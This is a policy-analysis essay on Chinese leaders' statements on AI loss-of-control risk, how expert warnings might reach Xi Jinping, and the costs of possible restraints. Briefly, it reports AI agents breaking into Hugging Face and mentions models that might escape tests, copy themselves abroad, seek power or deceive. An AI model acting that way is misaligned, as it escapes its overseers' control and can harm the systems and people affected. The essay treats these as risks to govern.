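Some scholars think talk of human extinction distracts from more ordinary failures. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI, are unreliable and hard to explain. At the time he dismissed the idea that people might misuse AI to create weapons, and worried more about fraud using faked videos.

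Zhang has also argued that an intelligent machine needs some freedom, so complete human control would limit its intelligence. If he is right, Xi could not have both the most capable AI and full control over it. Advisers could use this argument to recommend looser control or less capable machines, depending on whether they favoured speed or caution. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a commercial reason to emphasise present-day faults.

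Since 2024 the two camps have become harder to tell apart. Huang wants faster work on defences, Xue wants AI in more workplaces, and officials who favour development now routinely promise to keep it under control. Security officials worry more openly about American models, but this worry can be a reason to build Chinese models faster. Sharper warnings have also become more acceptable, as Xue was able to describe self-improving AI in People's Daily as a danger.

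Public opinion may be changing too. *Technological trade-offs* cites a state think tank's report in which the share of workers who feared being replaced by AI rose from 49 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025. Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, says in the same article that it is hard to know whether the elite fear the technology itself or the public's growing anxiety about it. Public fear helped the critics of inland reactors and genetically modified rice. But workers who fear for their jobs are more likely to want protection from layoffs than tests for loss of control over AI.

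### Foreign scientists and executives

The best-documented warning to Xi came from Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state. In July 2023, on his last visit to Beijing, Kissinger told Xi about the catastrophic risks of AI, according to The Economist. He had helped restore relations between the United States and China in the 1970s. Chinese leaders had trusted him for decades, and he could warn Xi directly instead of relying on an editor or secretary to forward his message.

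China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that October and attended the Bletchley summit in November. Kissinger may have encouraged both decisions, but Chinese officials had other reasons, including wanting to help write international rules. Nobody has published Xi's reply to Kissinger. After the visit, American executives and former officials continued to hold informal talks with Chinese counterparts, partly about AI's dangers.

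Scientists have a more regular forum in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao helps to convene. Its first statement, signed near Oxford in October 2023, called for global action to prevent "unacceptable risks to humanity". At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants urged researchers to shut down models that seemed to seek power, copy themselves or deceive people. Signing these statements does not give foreign scientists access to Xi, but their Chinese colleagues can attach a statement to an internal report or cite it in a lecture as evidence that more than a few people in Beijing share the concern.

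Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, travelled to Shanghai in July 2025 for one of these dialogues. He also spoke at the World AI Conference, where he compared developing advanced AI to raising a tiger cub. He argued that countries could cooperate on preventing AI from taking control even while they competed in other areas. Li Qiang addressed the same conference and announced Chinese support for the organisation that became WAICO. Li or his staff may well have heard about Hinton's speech, but no public evidence shows that Hinton privately advised Li or Xi. China's wish to spread AI also explains WAICO better than Hinton's request does.

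Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that a delegation from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety group, visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 and briefed its employees. The delegation could bring useful knowledge back to China, where Concordia already works with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It is unclear whether the visitors reported to any Chinese official afterwards.

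On 13 October the same month, Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee, met foreign executives representing the advisory board of Tsinghua's School of Economics and Management, led by the board's chairman, Tim Cook. The discussion focused on the development and governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). Ding said that China should develop, apply and govern the technology, and welcomed the executives' support for WAICO. They praised China's achievements and promised to remain in its market.

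This looks like a courtesy meeting. The board has brought business leaders to Tsinghua since 2000, and executives who want to sell products in China have good reason to be agreeable. Someone may have raised loss of control over AI, but Xinhua reports no specific proposal. Showing that Ding used the executives' advice would require evidence of what they recommended and of a later decision that followed it, such as an order for ministries to test advanced models. Without that evidence, the meeting shows only that Ding was willing to discuss AI with them.

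## What Chinese leaders have said about AI risk

As far as outsiders know, Xi first used the term "loss of control" (*shikong*) about AI in public on 17 July 2026. Chinese leaders had been saying since at least 2018 that AI must stay "controllable", and their language about its risks had become stronger and more specific. The change shows that the danger had come to their attention, but not who raised it, because diplomats, regulators and foreign scientists were using many of the same words as China's AI experts.

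| Date | Speaker and occasion | Key words on risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Xi, Politburo study session | 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable and controllable) |
| July 2024 | Central Committee, Third Plenum | 人工智能安全监管制度 (oversight systems for AI safety) |
| April 2025 | Xi, Politburo study session | 前所未遇风险挑战 (risks and challenges never met before) |
| January 2026 | Xi, Politburo study session | 防范相关风险 (guard against related risks) |
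| June 2026 | Li Qiang, World Economic Forum meeting | "losing control of technology" (reported in English) |
| 8 July 2026 | Xi, meeting of scientists in Beijing | "双刃剑"效应日益显现 (the "double-edged sword" effect is increasingly apparent) |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi, World AI Conference | 防范失控 (forestall loss of control) |

### From 2018 to 2025

At the Politburo's first session on AI, in October 2018, leaders called for the technology to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". The phrase is broad enough to cover a leak of personal data, a chatbot that criticises the party, or a weapon that fires on the wrong people. Xi repeated it in 2025, as Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI point out in Webster and Loke's forum.

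The Third Plenum of July 2024 made a more concrete request for "oversight systems", which need an agency, rules and staff. Officials are supposed to carry out Central Committee decisions, but in spring 2025 ChinaTalk's contributor wrote that the clause had "yet to bear any substantive fruit".

Chinese officials meanwhile used more vivid language abroad. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI quotes both men in its memo.

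At the Politburo's second session on AI, in April 2025, Xi spoke of "unprecedented" opportunities and "unprecedented" risks, according to CSIS's translation, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. The Chinese text uses a different word for each, calling the opportunities *qiansuoweiyou* (never existing before) and the risks *qiansuoweiyu* (never encountered before), though Xi's staff may only have wanted to avoid repeating a word. Wagner and Zhou note that Chinese leaders had never before called AI's risks unprecedented. The readout also had a whole paragraph on safety, which usually gets only a sentence or two in such documents.

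Xi asked officials to build systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response", in CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He did not explain what these would involve. For an advanced model, monitoring could mean regularly testing whether it helps with cyberattacks. Early warning could mean alerting a government office when the model crosses a danger threshold, and emergency response could mean a reliable way to shut it down.

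In the same speech, Xi also used "controllable" (*kekong*) to mean independent of foreign suppliers, when he discussed China's chips and basic software. A count of how often a Chinese leader mentions control will therefore include some passages about dependence on American technology.

### The speeches of 2026

On 20 January, Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it with the industrial revolution, according to OODA Loop's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026).

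Ten days later the Politburo held a study session on future industries. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, the industry ministry's institute, gave the lecture. Two months earlier, CAICT researchers had given loss of control over artificial general intelligence a medium-low priority. According to the readout translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi told officials to "guard against related risks" and to combine "flexible deregulation" with "effective oversight". This was much weaker than his language in April 2025, though he was discussing many technologies at once.

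In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum on Xi's speech of 17 July, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS wrote that he had "sounded the alarm" about loss of control at the January session. The readout of that session does not contain the term "loss of control". She may have had in mind a fuller text of his remarks, which the party sometimes publishes later.

Premier Li Qiang used stronger words on 24 June at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian. He warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" and said there could be "serious consequences" if governance did not keep up, according to AFP's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026). He had been talking about AI, but the warning covered technology in general and was a small part of his speech. Chan (2026) reported in *Premier says China’s tech advancements an 'opportunity'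 for the world* that Li mainly defended China's technological progress and denied that state subsidies were the chief reason for it.

On 8 July Xi addressed about 4,300 people in Beijing, including members of both academies. In the last of the speech's six points, on ethics and security, he said that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly apparent as they spread (full text in Hubei Daily, 2026). Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". That is a fair reading, although Xi gave no example of anything that had gone wrong.

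He also extended monitoring, early warning and emergency response from AI to science and technology as a whole, and asked for better protection of key sites and facilities. He did not use the word *shikong*. Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026) omits the sentence about the double-edged sword, so a foreign analyst relying on that English account would have missed his clearest remark that day about AI's dangers.

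Xi made risk the second of four points in his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". In the same paragraph he objected to countries "overstretching the national security concept", evidently referring to American restrictions on technology.

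The sentence about loss of control comes near the end of the speech. In the official English version, people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese version ties this more closely to speed, so that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures. AI safety researchers make a similar argument because they fear AI's abilities will outpace methods of controlling it. Earlier, Xi asked how humans should get along with machines once machines begin to think. But he used the word *shikong* ("loss of control") only once, and he did not describe a system that resists being switched off or specify any of the measures.

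Ding Xuexiang's remarks to foreign executives that October, about developing, applying and governing AI, were more general than Xi's.

### How to trace an expert's influence

The officials who draft Xi's speeches can take a phrase from an expert's report, a ministry's paper, a foreign statement or an older speech. A similarity between an expert's words and Xi's is therefore weak evidence of influence by itself. To infer influence soundly, a researcher needs a distinctive phrase, evidence that the experts used it first, a plausible route from them to the drafters, and the absence of a more common source. It also matters whether the phrase still means the same thing in Xi's speech.

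Zhou Bowen's "AI-45° Law" would pass this test easily. If Xi spoke of 45 degrees, he would almost certainly have got the idea from Zhou or somebody quoting him, and Zhou can reach officials through his laboratory. "Double-edged sword" fails because people use the phrase about almost every technology. Zheng Nanning had used it about AI before he lectured to the Politburo, and Xi used it 15 months after the lecture, but Xi could have got it elsewhere.

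### "Public good"

Xue Lan was the lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good". In economics, a public good is something everyone can enjoy without using it up, such as clean air or the eradication of a disease. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024, including Xue, used the same language in their statement. They reasoned that a country that prevents an AI disaster protects everybody, including countries that contributed nothing, so governments should share the work.

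In April 2025 Xi said that AI could be an "international public good". At first sight, there is good reason to think the experts influenced his wording. The phrase is fairly distinctive when applied to AI, the experts had used it before he did, and Xue had lectured the Politburo three times.

However, Xi was referring to AI itself, not AI safety, and went on to talk about helping poorer countries develop their technology. He also said "international" (*guoji*), where Xue's report had "global" (*quanqiu*), a difference missing from Xinhua's English report. ChinaTalk's contributor argues that "global" treats the world as a single whole, while "international" only implies dealings between nations, which may favour some over others. On this reading, Xi was offering other countries a good deal if they worked with China on AI.

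Xi's speech in July 2026 supports this reading. He said China was committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI", and listed a United Nations resolution on building countries' AI capacity, plans for international cooperation, and WAICO. He then promised training places, centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Training places are not public goods in the economic sense, because only one person can fill each place.

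The phrase also had a more ordinary source. Chinese officials had for years called the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme to build infrastructure abroad, an international public good, so Xi's drafters only had to apply the phrase to a new technology.

### Early warning

ChinaTalk's contributor also saw the experts' influence in Xi's April 2025 call for early warning. Two months earlier, CnAISDA had called for "early warning thresholds" in documents it handed out at its launch in Paris. The timing is consistent with that influence, and the idea could plausibly have reached Xi through the network's government backers.

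But Chinese officials had been writing about early warning for years. Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in AI ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a revised national emergency plan from February 2025. Zhang Jun asked the Security Council in 2023 for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms". A warning system also differs from a threshold, which is the point at which a model counts as dangerous and which scientists have to do technical work to find. The system Xi described could be used to monitor almost anything. When he applied the same three steps to all science and technology on 8 July 2026, he seemed to be using them as a general method for handling emergencies.

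The experts may still have had an earlier, less direct influence. Xue, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 guidelines, may have helped to put the phrase "early warning" into official language. Any drafter could then use it without knowing where it came from. Comparing phrases cannot prove this kind of influence, because by 2026 the phrase was in too many documents.

### "Loss of control"

*Shikong* is an everyday word that Chinese speakers also use about a car or a crowd. Xue and Yao had warned of the danger in *Science* in 2024, but Xi's drafters could have taken the idea from many other sources. The regulator's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 used the term in September 2025, and Li Qiang gave his warning in Dalian three weeks before Xi's speech. Geoffrey Hinton had warned about AI taking control at the same Shanghai conference a year earlier. *China urges global consensus on balancing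 AI development, security*, an AFP report on that conference published in Dawn, lists "the potential loss of technological control" among the ethical questions that AI had raised.

Xi's meaning is closer to the experts' here than it was with "public good", because he was talking about AI itself and how fast it is progressing. Their concept, or something close to it, reached his speech, but outsiders can't tell who conveyed it.

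Another phrase in Xi's speech, "inherent and secondary risks" (*neisheng he yansheng fengxian*), may be easier to trace. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 had sorted risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and those that follow indirectly from its use. It used the same Chinese words for the first and third categories. The pairing is unusual enough to suggest that the speech's drafters had consulted the framework or a paper based on it. If so, there is better evidence that the regulator's technical staff and the specialists who advised them influenced this speech than that any famous scientist did.

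If a leader now spoke of "long-horizon loss of control", as Yao did the day after Xi's speech, that would be much stronger evidence of Yao's influence than the word *shikong* alone.

### Other reasons for the stronger language

Diplomacy explains where the strongest words appeared. Li Qiang spoke about the risk of losing control of AI at a forum for international business leaders, and Xi did so at an international conference the day after the founding of WAICO. Xi did not use the term when he addressed Chinese scientists on 8 July. China also had reason to sound responsible that summer because it had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI with the United States after Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May (Fortune, 2026). But diplomacy does not explain why Xi said in the 8 July speech that AI's harmful side was already becoming apparent. His audience was mostly Chinese, and Xinhua left the sentence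 out of its English account, which it is unlikely to have done if he had wanted to impress foreigners.

Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, argues in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders worry more about AI risk because Chinese models are approaching the frontier. While those models lagged, she writes, decision-makers thought it was enough to regulate how people used AI and made the safety of the underlying models a low priority. The timing fits her argument, since DeepSeek's success came a few months before Xi spoke of unprecedented risks, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its powerful Kimi K3 model at the time of the July 2026 conference.

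Lu also notes that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, and she sees its prominent place on 17 July as a sign of change. Xi's earlier remarks partly support this. Risk came in the fifth of six paragraphs on his speech in April 2025, in the last of six in January 2026, and in the last of his six points on 8 July. It moved up only on 17 July, when his audience included foreigners. Lu's explanation is itself partly diplomatic, because she thinks a country with strong models and ambitions to lead has to engage with other countries' concerns. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic".

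Xi may also want more power over Chinese AI companies. New laws and monitoring would give officials that power however dangerous AI is, and Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open-source models, possibly to stop know-how from leaking abroad. This motive could explain much of what Xi said about laws and monitoring, but it explains less well why he connected loss of control with the speed of technical progress. He also encouraged open-source AI in the same speech, and a leader who cared only about power over companies would not encourage them to publish models that the state cannot take back. Neither July speech mentions the political content of chatbots' answers, which China's technical standards list first.

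Accidents abroad are the easiest explanation to test because they have dates. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, so the attack cannot have prompted Li's speech on 24 June or Xi's on 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, the day before Xi spoke in Shanghai. His staff could have added a sentence overnight, but they had very probably finished the speech by then, because they released it with an official translation the day he gave it. The attack more likely affected later statements, such as the state security minister's warning in September about American models. Earlier incidents may have worried Xi before July, but he named none in either speech.

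### Rising concern or continuity

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called Xi's April 2025 remarks his "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date" and thought they showed that CnAISDA was gaining influence. MIRI describes Xi's speech of 17 July 2026 as a warning that AI could escape human control. That reasonably summarizes one sentence of the speech, but MIRI's memo omits the first of Xi's four points, a call for every industry to benefit from AI.

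Wagner and Zhou are more cautious. They agree that the language of April 2025 suggests "elevated concern", but think that it "amplifies rather than redirects" what leaders were already saying. Helen Toner was struck by how little had changed since 2018. She noted that the readout did not mention large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence, although she allowed that leaders might be playing these down for outsiders. In his July 2026 speech, Xi talked about thinking machines and loss of control, which weakens her argument, but he still did not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

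Arcesati accepts that the reference to loss of control was new. She doubts that Xi uses "control" the way foreign safety researchers do, because in Chinese policy the word can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay on human control of AI that, by her account, defined control broadly enough to include preserving people's own judgement and power. By that definition, a student who lets a chatbot do all his thinking has lost control, even if the chatbot does exactly what he asks. Yao lists a similar danger, "cognitive erosion", separately from loss of control.

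Together, the two July speeches are fairly good evidence that Xi worries more about AI than he did in 2018, but much weaker evidence that he expects a catastrophe. If he thought AI might kill millions of people, he would probably say more than one sentence about forestalling loss of control, though he might keep such a fear private to avoid alarming the public and investors. Officials who have to act on that sentence must also decide what kind of loss of control he means. If he is worried about systems that people cannot stop, they should test advanced models before release. If he is worried about people who no longer think for themselves, they could start with rules for schools.

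## What Xi would have to weigh before restraining AI

Xi could accept everything in an expert's warning about AI and still decide to keep developing it. He might think slowing down is the greater danger, or that the Americans will build the technology whatever China does.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Xi sees a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, and that American laboratories account for eight of those ten percentage points because they are ahead. If China alone stopped developing advanced systems, the chance would fall only to 8 percent. Stopping would prevent a catastrophe in two cases out of 100, because in the rest either none was coming or an American laboratory would cause one anyway. If both countries stopped, nearly all the danger would disappear. With these beliefs, he would refuse to stop alone, might agree to stop together, and would probably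 accept precautions that required little sacrifice in the meantime. An expert who wants more than that has to persuade him about what China would give up as well as about the danger.

### Reasons to press on

Xi wants AI in every industry, partly because he expects it to raise growth. In DigiChina's forum on his July 2026 speech, Rebecca Arcesati writes that the party has high hopes for "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the world. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays mostly by people who attended that month's World AI Conference, says more than 200 robotics companies exhibited there. It also says the party assesses regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation, and social stability. Attracting AI companies helps a leader on the first three.

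Limits on the most advanced models would hurt growth less than it seems, because factories and hospitals can use models that already exist. China could delay the next model and still get much of the benefit. But Xi would have to believe that the existing models are good enough, while companies tell him that the next one will do far more.

American export controls make restraint harder to argue for. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Chinese companies therefore still train their best models largely on foreign hardware, which they reach through partners abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*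 (2026). Many Chinese officials would now see an expert's proposal to limit training as something Washington was already trying to impose.

Chip policy also suggests that Chinese leaders do not put speed above everything else. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can get under licence, because China was building its own. If he is right about the reason, Beijing is accepting slower progress to become independent. It could also accept a delay for safety if it cared about safety as much as independence.

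Fear of falling behind affects what kind of limit Xi might accept. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve talks. Xi has no such lead, but a joint limit at a fixed level of AI ability would suit China because it could catch up to the limit while the United States waited. That gives Xi a reason to want such a limit and Trump a reason to refuse it.

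Open models bring China customers and influence abroad. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, writes in the DigiChina forum that the models' popularity gives China a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on its technology, since there are few cheap, open American alternatives. Companies also look overseas because chatbots and other text services earn them little at home. Graylin and colleagues describe foreign demand as the companies' main source of growth.

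### Reasons to hold back

The party wants to control any technology that could organise people or inform them without its permission. Restraining AI companies would extend that control, and the state is already acquiring the means to do so. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and central and local governments are seeking shares in AI start-ups, according to Graylin and colleagues. A government shareholder can stop a risky release from inside the company, but it also loses money if the company falls behind.

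Social stability is another reason for caution. At the July conference, Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, heard participants ask whether humanoid robots should have identity numbers from factory to scrapyard so that somebody could monitor them. Ideas like this appeal to officials who already supervise people in a similar way. Identity numbers would help after a robot injured someone, but they would do little about a model that copied itself to computers abroad.

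The national security case for restraint is stronger. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found software weaknesses that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon match them. If a Chinese company published such a model, criminals or a foreign government could use it against Chinese banks and power stations. Security officials could therefore support a limit even if they don't worry about machines escaping human control.

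China's standing abroad gives Xi a weaker incentive to restrain AI. Xiaomeng Lu thinks China must engage with foreign concerns if it wants to lead, and points to a call for binding "red lines" on AI that more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed in 2025. But the governments that China tries hardest to win over mainly want access to AI. When the United Nations invited submissions before its July 2026 meeting on AI governance in Geneva, most non-government groups put safety first, while governments gave priority to building their own capacity. Xi can please the governments he is courting with training places and cheap models.

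Most of these reasons favour supervising AI companies more closely, but they give Xi much less cause to stop any company from building a more powerful model.

### Four requests and their costs

An expert could ask Xi to make companies report dangerous incidents, test models before release, stop publishing the most powerful ones, or stop training them.

| Request | Likely cost to Xi's aims | Nearest Chinese measure | Who enforces it | What it mainly covers |
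|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Low | Cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025 | Internet regulator | Attacks, breakdowns and data leaks |
| Pre-release testing | Low to moderate | Security assessments under the 2023 rules on generative AI | Internet regulator | Content and data security |
| Limits on open models | High | Export restrictions reportedly under consideration in July 2026 | Probably the commerce ministry | Probably the loss of know-how to foreigners |
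| Halt to frontier training | Very high | Only a legal scholar's proposal | Nobody; the proposal would empower the State Council | Catastrophic risk |

**Incident reporting** requires the least sacrifice. Under the internet regulator's National Measures for the Administration of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. If an AI agent broke into a bank's network and did enough damage, the bank would have to report it like any other break-in. A developer whose model tried to escape from a test and failed would probably have nothing to report, because the rules depend on harm to networks and data. Safety researchers could still learn a great deal from such a near miss. Adding near misses to the rules would take little effort, but companies would have to give evidence against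 themselves, and local officials would have their usual reasons to keep bad news from Beijing.

**Pre-release testing** would also build on an existing system. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the regulator and six other government bodies issued in 2023, require a security assessment for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The standards for these assessments prioritise political content. The measures exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public in China, so a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without an assessment under these rules.

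In July 2026 Lu described China's requirements for foundation models, the general models companies build products on, as modest. Schaefer expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Chinese laboratories already have some suitable tests. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's.

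The obstacle is how regulators interpret "safety". People close to them told Graylin and colleagues that in practice it meant security and control of information, with little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. The regulator's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers these dangers, but it is not binding, and Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of obeying the rules. Companies would probably test whether their models help users make biological weapons if the regulator added this to the compulsory assessment, but many might not if it were only recommended.

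**Limits on open models** would mean giving up much more, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Officials had earlier met large technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the most capable ones, including some not yet released. But the heads of Chinese laboratories said they had felt no pressure to stop publishing. Graylin and colleagues suggest that the laboratories may not have been told, that officials may disagree, or that the planned restriction may be narrower than the reports implied.

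An export control meant to protect Chinese know-how would be a poor safety measure, because it could keep a model from foreigners but leave it available to a criminal in China. An expert could instead ask that companies withhold only models that fail a test for dangerous abilities. Xi would sacrifice less this way, and the sacrifice may shrink further anyway because, as Schaefer points out, the expense of training larger models tempts companies to keep them closed and charge for them.

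**A halt to frontier training**, meaning the training of the most powerful new models, is not something these rules provide for. The closest thing is Zhou Hui's proposal to let the State Council suspend particular high-risk AI technologies. A halt would also be hard to enforce, because Chinese inspectors can visit a data centre in Guizhou but would have much more trouble checking what a Chinese company was training through a partner abroad.

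Xi would also need the Americans to stop, but Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Of the four requests, this one would do the most to reduce the risk of losing control of AI during development, but it is also the one Xi has the least reason to grant.

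### The dialogue with the United States

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency, and made little progress. Singer says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted.

China and the United States tried again in September 2026. At a round of the two countries' trade talks in New York, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent held what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI under those talks, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Xi and Trump then met in Washington and agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which differ slightly. The American statement uses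 Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI", and it schedules the next exchange "by November 2026" rather than "in November 2026".

United Daily News later reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date for the exchange. Whether they met that day remains unconfirmed.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Bessent later told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this, and TechRadar reports that neither government had explained how it would work. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that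 disputes over AI chips continued.

The incident channel would be useful if each side could quickly tell the other that an apparent attack was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Beijing or Washington could convince the other that AI agents inside its infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. Stephen Wu, an investor, wants to know whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) stresses that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis. Without that habit, a Chinese official who receives an alarming message may not believe it.

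Testing is the most promising subject for Chinese experts. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trade officials cannot discuss this without help from people who have run such tests. If He Lifeng's office asks the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT for a briefing, researchers there can explain the dangers to a Politburo member's staff without first getting a report past an editor. They can also tell a ministry that China needs better tests of its own to negotiate well.

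But the ministry's account of the September talks names no scientist, and officials who spend most of their time on tariffs may treat safety as one more thing to trade. Singer warns against a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety measures. Even the hope of such a deal could do harm, because a government that expects a concession in return for a safety measure has a reason not to adopt it without one.

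The talks could also damage the experts' reputations. Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues that they doubted the United States would honour an agreement, and often remarked that AI diplomacy had nobody like Kissinger, whom both sides trusted. A scientist closely associated with the dialogue would look naive if it collapsed. For now, the dialogue probably helps specialists in testing a little and does almost nothing for people who want a halt.

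### Whether it would take an accident

Many people doubt that leaders will restrain a useful technology before it has killed someone. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that AI mistakes in war would repeatedly kill people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He was talking about military commanders who rely on machines under pressure, but his argument also applies to companies under pressure from competitors. There is some support for this doubt in Chinese history, since the government created its disease control bureau after COVID-19 and stopped approving reactors only after Fukushima.

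However, China issued its rules on generative AI in July 2023, less than eight months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, without a Chinese AI disaster forcing it to. Regulators could see that chatbots might say things the party forbade. Xi and Trump also agreed in May 2026 to open talks on AI, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Singer's account of that period suggests that a demonstration can sometimes prompt governments to act as an accident would, since they were already alarmed by what the new models could find in old software.

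Each of these early measures required little sacrifice from Xi, gave the party more control, or did both. None of them made a Chinese company delay a powerful model because it might cause a catastrophe. The accident argument is therefore wrong about precautions in general but may well be right about those that require a large sacrifice.

An accident need not happen in China to influence its leaders, since Fukushima was in Japan. The Hugging Face break-in was a small test of this. The leaders agreed on the incident channel two months later, and although they might have done so anyway, the break-in gave them an obvious reason. The break-in does not seem to have led to any Chinese restriction that required a significant sacrifice. A foreign accident can also push leaders away from restraint. If officials conclude that American models are dangerous because they are American, they will want better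 Chinese ones sooner.

Waiting for an accident before acting is reasonable only if the first serious one is small enough to learn from. Liao wants governments to work out in advance how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Chinese experts could also work out how errors in civilian systems could cause serious accidents, and have a proposal ready, because leaders will want one they can sign within days of an accident.

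### Speed and correction under one leader

If a warning did convince Xi, he could act faster than most heads of government because he would not need to win a vote in an independent legislature or defend the decision in court. In July 2021, the General Offices of the Central Committee and the State Council ordered companies that taught core school subjects to become non-profit and barred them from raising money on the stock market. Within days, investors sold off shares in the largest companies. An AI company could hardly refuse a similar order.

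Even if Xi orders a halt quickly, though, it may not be carried out quickly or fully. After the 2021 crackdown on tutoring, many parents kept paying for private lessons in secret. A city government that depends on an AI company for jobs and taxes might announce a halt but overlook the company's computers abroad. An order to stop at a danger threshold also can't work until researchers can measure that threshold, and Xi cannot speed up their work just by demanding it.

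If Xi makes a decision quickly and alone, it may be wrong, and his subordinates will hesitate to tell him. He might restrict useful AI research because of an exaggerated report, or he might decide that the internet regulator has the danger under control and stop asking about it. The second error seems more likely because it requires him to give up less.

The strict COVID-19 controls are the best recent test. If Dimitrov is right, leaders knew how unpopular the controls were before the protests of late 2022 and still did not change course. Once they decided to, they abandoned most of the controls within weeks. Concentrated power meant that nobody else could safely reopen the question until Xi was ready, but it did not slow the reversal itself.

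Sharing power does not guarantee that leaders will correct their mistakes either. In 1980 the Central Committee asked couples to have only one child, after the missile scientist Song Jian and his colleagues had calculated that China's population could pass four billion within a century. Their warning persuaded the leaders to impose a harsh restraint, even though births per woman had already fallen by more than half during the 1970s. The party kept the policy under several leaders, most of whom shared power far more than Xi does, and did not let all couples have a second child until 2016. By then a large bureaucracy depended on enforcing the policy.

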